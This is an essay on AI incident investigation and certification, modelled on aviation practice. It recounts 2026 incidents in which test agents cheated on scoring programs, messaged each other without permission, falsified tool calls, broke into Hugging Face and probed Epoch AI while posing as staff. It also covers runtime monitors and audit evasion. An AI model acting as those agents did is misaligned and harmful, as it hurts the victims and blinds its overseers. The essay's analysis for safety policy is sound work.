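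A voice recorder stores what pilots said but not what they thought. A trace has a similar limit, even if it includes the model's written reasoning. METR and Redwood used AI agents to label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. In 97 transcripts, the reasoning showed interest in the program that would score the agent's test, and in 89 it showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. Even if the labels are right, they describe the reasons the attacking agents wrote down, which may not be what drove their behaviour.

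A fuller explanation would have to cover the model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour changes. A change would be strong evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model could be very expensive.

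Rerunning an incident may not reproduce it. A model usually chooses each token partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change one token, which may change everything after it. Websites may have changed since the original run, and other agents may no longer be there to influence the one under investigation.

A single rerun in which the agent behaves well proves little. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, ten reruns have about a 10% chance of showing it, and an investigator would need about 300 for a 95% chance. But reruns also allow experiments that are impossible after a plane crash, because a flight simulator can reproduce the aircraft's movements but not the same crew with no memory of the flight. If an agent's instructions told it to keep trying, an investigator could run it 300 times with that order and 300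 times without it, then compare how often it misbehaved.

These experiments require access to the model. The METR and Redwood investigators could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted access. That was a reasonable security measure, but it meant the investigators had to rely on the recordings.

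### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in took place while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. The table combines dates from the investigators with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
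| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents begin their main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
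| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 29 July to 16 August | Three outside investigators make three visits to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the breach itself. Its staff later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the company's logs and from agent logs left on another system, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it did not know which model was involved or who was running it, as the forensic software company ElcomSoft noted. Accident investigators can usually identify an aircraft from its registration, but Hugging Face had to wait five days for OpenAI to come forward.

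The people leading OpenAI's response on 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They unintentionally erased the messages when they rebuilt the affected service. An aviation investigator would try to preserve that kind of evidence before anyone repaired the damage.

In its August account, OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

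The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. Their conclusions changed as they received more records.

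| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified some tool calls |

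OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

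During the third visit, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the larger set. If that set had covered only 95% of messages, they would have traced 99 or more less than 4% of the time. This check matters whenever a company chooses which records an investigator sees, and it requires a second source that the company did not filter in the same way.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a misleading description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign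 that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. They thought people would have made fewer errors but could not have read so much in six days.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the breach extended or whether the proposed fixes would work. The end date also excluded the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

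OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that the report noted any other removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing.

METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledged that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI's openness. Unlike METR, which relies on companies to invite it in, the NTSB doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate a crash.

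A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". GovAI concluded that the voluntary investigations of this and similar incidents had produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope had left important questions unanswered.

### Two accounts of the same incident

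On 20 October 2026, about 40 AI agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, had told them to find the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and never to give up. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a decoy and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

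Trajectory learned what had happened when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Epoch then agreed to further tests in which the agents had internet access. Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November.

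Epoch AI and Trajectory both published accounts on 13 November. Epoch described three events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and said that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory admitted that it did not have Epoch's permission for the first test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It also disclosed that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*).

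Two accounts are more useful than one because each organisation has evidence that the other lacks. Epoch's server logs can show how many requests arrived, while Trajectory's transcripts contain the agents' instructions and reasoning. But the accounts are not fully independent, because Epoch relied on Trajectory to identify the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not verify this itself.

Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more to set standards than any bill before a parliament. Epoch has proposed that such tests should require, at a minimum, informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. These standards are sensible. But the pressure to be open works only if the victim notices the intrusion, learns who was responsible and is willing to go public. Two of the organisations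 whose systems Anthropic's models had entered did not notice until Anthropic told them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board for investigating computer security failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an order President Biden signed in 2021. Its members were senior officials and security experts from private companies, who served alongside their main jobs. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence.

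The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. In April 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got in, later realised it was inaccurate, and corrected it only months afterwards, when the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft later tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

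An outside board without legal powers can therefore correct a company's account and influence its behaviour, at least if the company cooperates. However, when Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, which had exposed several federal agencies, it reviewed a widespread software flaw instead. Some of its members also worked for competitors of the companies it examined and had to withdraw from those cases.

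In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had entered US telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could end the board's work without Congress. A board established by law would be harder to abolish, although the president can still put pressure on it, as Trump did when he removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

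### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the 2010s, with the NTSB as one of its models. Judging by the Hugging Face break-in, such a board would need the power to make a company preserve records, to choose which ones to examine, to question staff, to run the models involved and to publish without the company's approval. The law would also have to define which incidents qualify. A reasonable rule might cover any incident in which an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and give the board the option to investigate serious near misses.

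So far the US government has preferred voluntary measures. The October guidance advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to use independent external auditors, according to The National Law Review. A company that follows this advice could still choose the auditor and set the limits, much as OpenAI did.

An AI board could publish the basic facts of an incident within weeks and investigate the causes for longer. The objection that investigations are too slow is serious, because a developer might release several models in the year that a full aviation investigation often takes. But a board can warn people before its investigation ends. The NTSB made urgent recommendations about the Washington helicopter route 41 days after the collision, and METR and Redwood took about as long to publish after the attack on Hugging Face.

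Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, since a transcript can reveal how they build and train a model. US law lets the NTSB decide to publish a manufacturer's trade secrets if public safety requires it, after the company has had a chance to object. An AI board could work the same way, while keeping details of dangerous software flaws private until they are fixed.

Finding enough investigators would be harder. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the companies a board would investigate or hope to work with those companies again. The NTSB's party system would partly address this, because the developer's engineers could explain their systems while the board's staff controlled the evidence and wrote the conclusions. The board would also need its own computing budget. At the rate METR and Redwood used computing power, 30 days of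 analysis would cost about $2 million.

Fear of liability makes people less candid in investigations, as it does in incident reports. An AI investigation board could adopt the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but allows the underlying facts to be used. This would protect candid analysis without preventing victims from seeking compensation. The board would still need legal powers to compel cooperation, because some companies would refuse even with that protection.

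Unlike the NTSB, an AI board would also have no specialist regulator to receive its recommendations. The FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule for every airline, but no US agency has comparable authority over AI developers. Unless Congress created such a regulator, the board would have to address most of its recommendations to the companies and publish which recommendations they had ignored.

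## Certification and operating limits

Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved its design, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence for that approval. AI developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves what evidence they need before releasing a model.

### Severity, probability and software levels

A manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, known as failure conditions, and ranks them by their worst effect on the flight. The more severe the effect, the less often the failure is allowed to occur.

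| Failure condition | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |

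The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing a larger allowance. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the overall objective as less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion hours. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

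These rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The one-in-a-billion requirement therefore doesn't cover software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* points out.

Manufacturers usually follow the DO-178C standard, which sets more objectives for more critical software. Level D software has 26 objectives, while the more critical Level A has 71. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

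The testing also becomes more thorough. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the Level A tests would include one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true.

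Level A software still has no measured failure rate. Its level describes how carefully people wrote and checked it.

### Why testing isn't enough

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to prove by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when λ is one in a billion, which gives

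*t* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, the world's airlines together fly about 97 million hours a year, so they would need 31 years to complete the test. A single failure would raise the required test time to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

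The two NASA researchers also considered whether fixing errors during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

They also did not think that several separately written programs could solve the problem by voting, as sensors do. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Rare shared errors are also hard to find. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably not reveal it.

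Aviation combines evidence from a system's development with experience of using it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new airliner might make 1,000 test flights before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. The test flights and development evidence only have to justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

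An AI developer can collect test runs much faster than a manufacturer can collect flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one run in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without harm. If its monitor detects only 90% of harmful runs, it would need about 3.3 million runs without an alert. A large company could do that many runs, but the tests would have to resemble real use, the agent would have to behave the same way in tests as in real use, and a new model would need its own runs.

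Developers can build confidence in stages, as airlines do. After an AI agent completes 10,000 test runs without causing harm, its true rate of harm could still be as high as three in 10,000. If the developer then released it to the public and it completed a million runs on the first day, as many as 300 could be harmful. Limiting the release to 10,000 runs would lower that figure to three.

### Why learned models don't fit the rules

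DO-178C calls for engineers to connect every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. For example, if a warning must sound below a certain speed, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the speed with that limit.

The behaviour of a neural network that finds runways in camera images depends on millions of numbers that training adjusted together. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that engineers can't connect a particular requirement with particular numbers. They also struggle to write complete requirements, because the training images define much of what the network should do. If none of the images show a snow-covered runway, the network may miss one even though its code contains no mistake.

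Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also helps little. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing one image may run nearly every line yet show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

The difficulty is smaller for less critical functions, since Level D doesn't require these measurements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a low-criticality system could meet all the existing objectives if its developers followed certain practices.

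### What regulators have done so far

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing rules for machine learning. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much the system does without a person. At Level 0, it processes information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it can act under a person's oversight, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no human involvement.

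EASA wants evidence about the training data as well as the finished model. The developer must state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represents them, and watch for any drop in performance once the system is in service. The amount of evidence depends on the safety risk and on how far people will rely on the output.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications along these lines, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA's latest guidance paper, a draft published in June 2026, adds guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. EASA says comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

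The United States is further from having a method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, acknowledges that the industry doesn't have one. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and develop methods from experience. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service and will need different methods. The FAA doesn't appear to have published a second version of the roadmap.

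The FAA's roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were human, because this can obscure who is responsible for it. Even if an AI system does an autopilot's job, the FAA holds the system's designer responsible for how it performs.

Manufacturers are waiting for a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies whose standards regulators often accept. Their committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, was not among the committee's published documents in August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target date of June 2027 for a supporting document on reinforcement learning.

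None of this gives AI developers a finished method to copy. EASA still lists large language models, which underlie most AI agents, among the emerging technologies it wants to discuss. A US research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence.

### Runtime assurance

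If engineers can't verify a learned component, they can limit what happens when it goes wrong. In runtime assurance, the component controls the aircraft only while a simpler monitor detects that the aircraft is within set limits. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can accept much weaker evidence about the learned component.

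The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. The backup can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second, and up to one second may pass before braking begins. The distance the drone needs is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) = 20 × 1 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 70 metres

The monitor therefore switches control to the backup when the drone is 70 metres from the boundary, regardless of why the controller set that course or whether it was about to turn.

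The US Air Force uses a similar system to protect F-16 pilots, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the computer rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

The protection depends on the accuracy of the monitor's readings and the engineers' assumptions. If a sensor overstates the drone's distance from the boundary by 100 metres, the backup will start too late. Wider margins guard against this, but they also interrupt flights that would have been safe.

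### Defining a safe state for an agent

An aircraft's safety depends largely on physical quantities such as height and speed. Engineers know how these change, so they can design a manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to safety.

An AI agent's safety depends on what its actions mean and who has authorised them. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted, or it may destroy the only copy of their work, and the command is the same in both cases. Engineers can use the laws of motion to predict how an aircraft will respond, but they have no such laws for predicting what an agent will do next. Backups can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email.

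Stopping the agent is usually a good backup, but it can cause harm. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, staff may be left with two incomplete copies.

Runtime assurance is practical for requirements that a developer can state exactly. For example, ordinary software could block a purchasing agent from spending more than $500 or paying anyone outside a list of approved suppliers, and refer those purchases to a person. Engineers could test these rules thoroughly without understanding the model. The agent might still buy the wrong item, but the loss would have a known limit.

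Claude Code's auto mode has a similar structure, since a classifier checks each action and can return control to the user. But the classifier is a learned model, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. It can't replace a verified monitor, although it can judge actions that no simple rule covers.

### Examining AI agents like trainee controllers

Regulators approve people differently from machines. Nobody can trace an air traffic controller's decisions to a written requirement, so examiners watch trainees handle traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two AI agents.

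Researchers adapted the five-month basic course at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, to test AI agents. The course must meet the UK regulator's requirements. Agents could practise on about 30 simulated exercises. For the assessment, each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that it had not practised on. NATS instructors watched and wrote a report on each exercise, and a certified assessor used the reports to judge the agent in four areas. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which human trainees must also pass.

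Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy a set of constraints. Neither agent is a learned model. The researchers revised Hawk after the first assessment and retested it.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
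| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades are the most useful result because an automatic test that counted only lost separation would have given Hawk a perfect score. The assessor commented that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, which in the basic course is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. But trainees also learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the trainee gave no further instructions. The assessor listed six cases where Hawk failed to do this, and one unsafe instruction.

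At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by trainees and some by agents. Their grades were reasonably consistent, with an average correlation of 0.59, and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

Hawk's improvement is weaker evidence. The researchers revised Hawk using detailed comments on its first assessment, and they describe only three assessment exercises. If they reused those three, some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

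Ninety minutes is also a short examination for a machine. Examiners can't assume that an agent that handles three situations well will recognise an obvious danger in a fourth. They can assume this of a human trainee, because people share a great deal of common sense, but even a trainee who passes the basic course needs more training before controlling real traffic.

Developers of general-purpose agents could borrow the grading method. An experienced system administrator could review how an agent completed a task and fail the agent for taking a needless risk, even if nothing broke.

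### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of leading AI companies.

| Level | Length | What auditors could examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, through the same kind of connection customers use, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents |
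| 2 | Months | Several systems, internal records, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

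They recommended Level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI companies and Level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They estimated very roughly that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only Level 1 immediately achievable, though Levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

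AI Assurance Levels resemble aviation's software levels more in name than in purpose. A software level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and it determines how much work the manufacturer must do. An AI Assurance Level describes how confident the auditors are in their findings, and they could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

Aviation's approach is hard to apply directly to AI because one customer may use a model to draft a birthday message while another uses the same model to manage a power company's network. A developer that doesn't know how customers will use a model can't give it a single severity rating. The company deploying the model could rate its own use, much as a manufacturer rates each system on an aircraft by how severe the effects of a failure would be, and ask the developer for evidence appropriate to that rating.

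An aircraft's approval covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for significant changes. Brundage and colleagues similarly want each audit to state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a new model release. This is sensible, but at the current pace of releases many audits would lapse within months. Several of these researchers work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits.

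### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had completed the whole certification process before two crashes killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

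Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have required a different design.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but kept the rating.

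Rating a failure two steps too low allows it to happen about 10,000 times as often. A fleet of 380 aircraft, about as many as were in service at the time of the second crash, flies roughly 3,000 hours a day if each aircraft averages eight. Such a fleet would have one failure about every 33 days at the limit for major failures, compared with one in about 900 years at the limit for catastrophic failures.

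The FAA could have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. The employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited the delegation of safety-critical work and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

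Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The last two limits protect the aircraft even if the software acts on a false reading.

### Developers who assess their own models

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, since they usually choose which hazards to assess, which tests to run and what counts as passing. The 737 MAX case suggests that outsiders should check the severity ratings first, because those ratings determine how much other evidence is required. If a developer rates an agent's internet access as a minor hazard, it may follow its own procedures perfectly and still not provide enough protection.

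Outsiders should also check what the developer assumes about people. A developer may rate a dangerous command as a manageable risk because the user must approve it, just as Boeing relied on pilots to respond in time. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of such commands. Anthropic measured this and changed its product. Developers should likewise test the assumptions their safety arguments depend on and act on the results.

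A developer should review its ratings whenever an agent becomes more capable or gains new permissions, even if the rest of the product stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed its test agents open internet access based on a judgement it had made about weaker models. Boeing's rating for MCAS became outdated in a similar way.

Developers will still have to do most of the testing, because they understand their models best and outsiders have few qualified staff. The FAA relied on Boeing for similar reasons. An outside reviewer could check the developer's work without repeating every test by approving the severity ratings, choosing a sample of results to reproduce, and speaking privately with the staff who did the work. The reviewer would also need the authority to delay a release, because a company that has already announced a launch date has a strong reason to accept its own explanation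 of a bad result.
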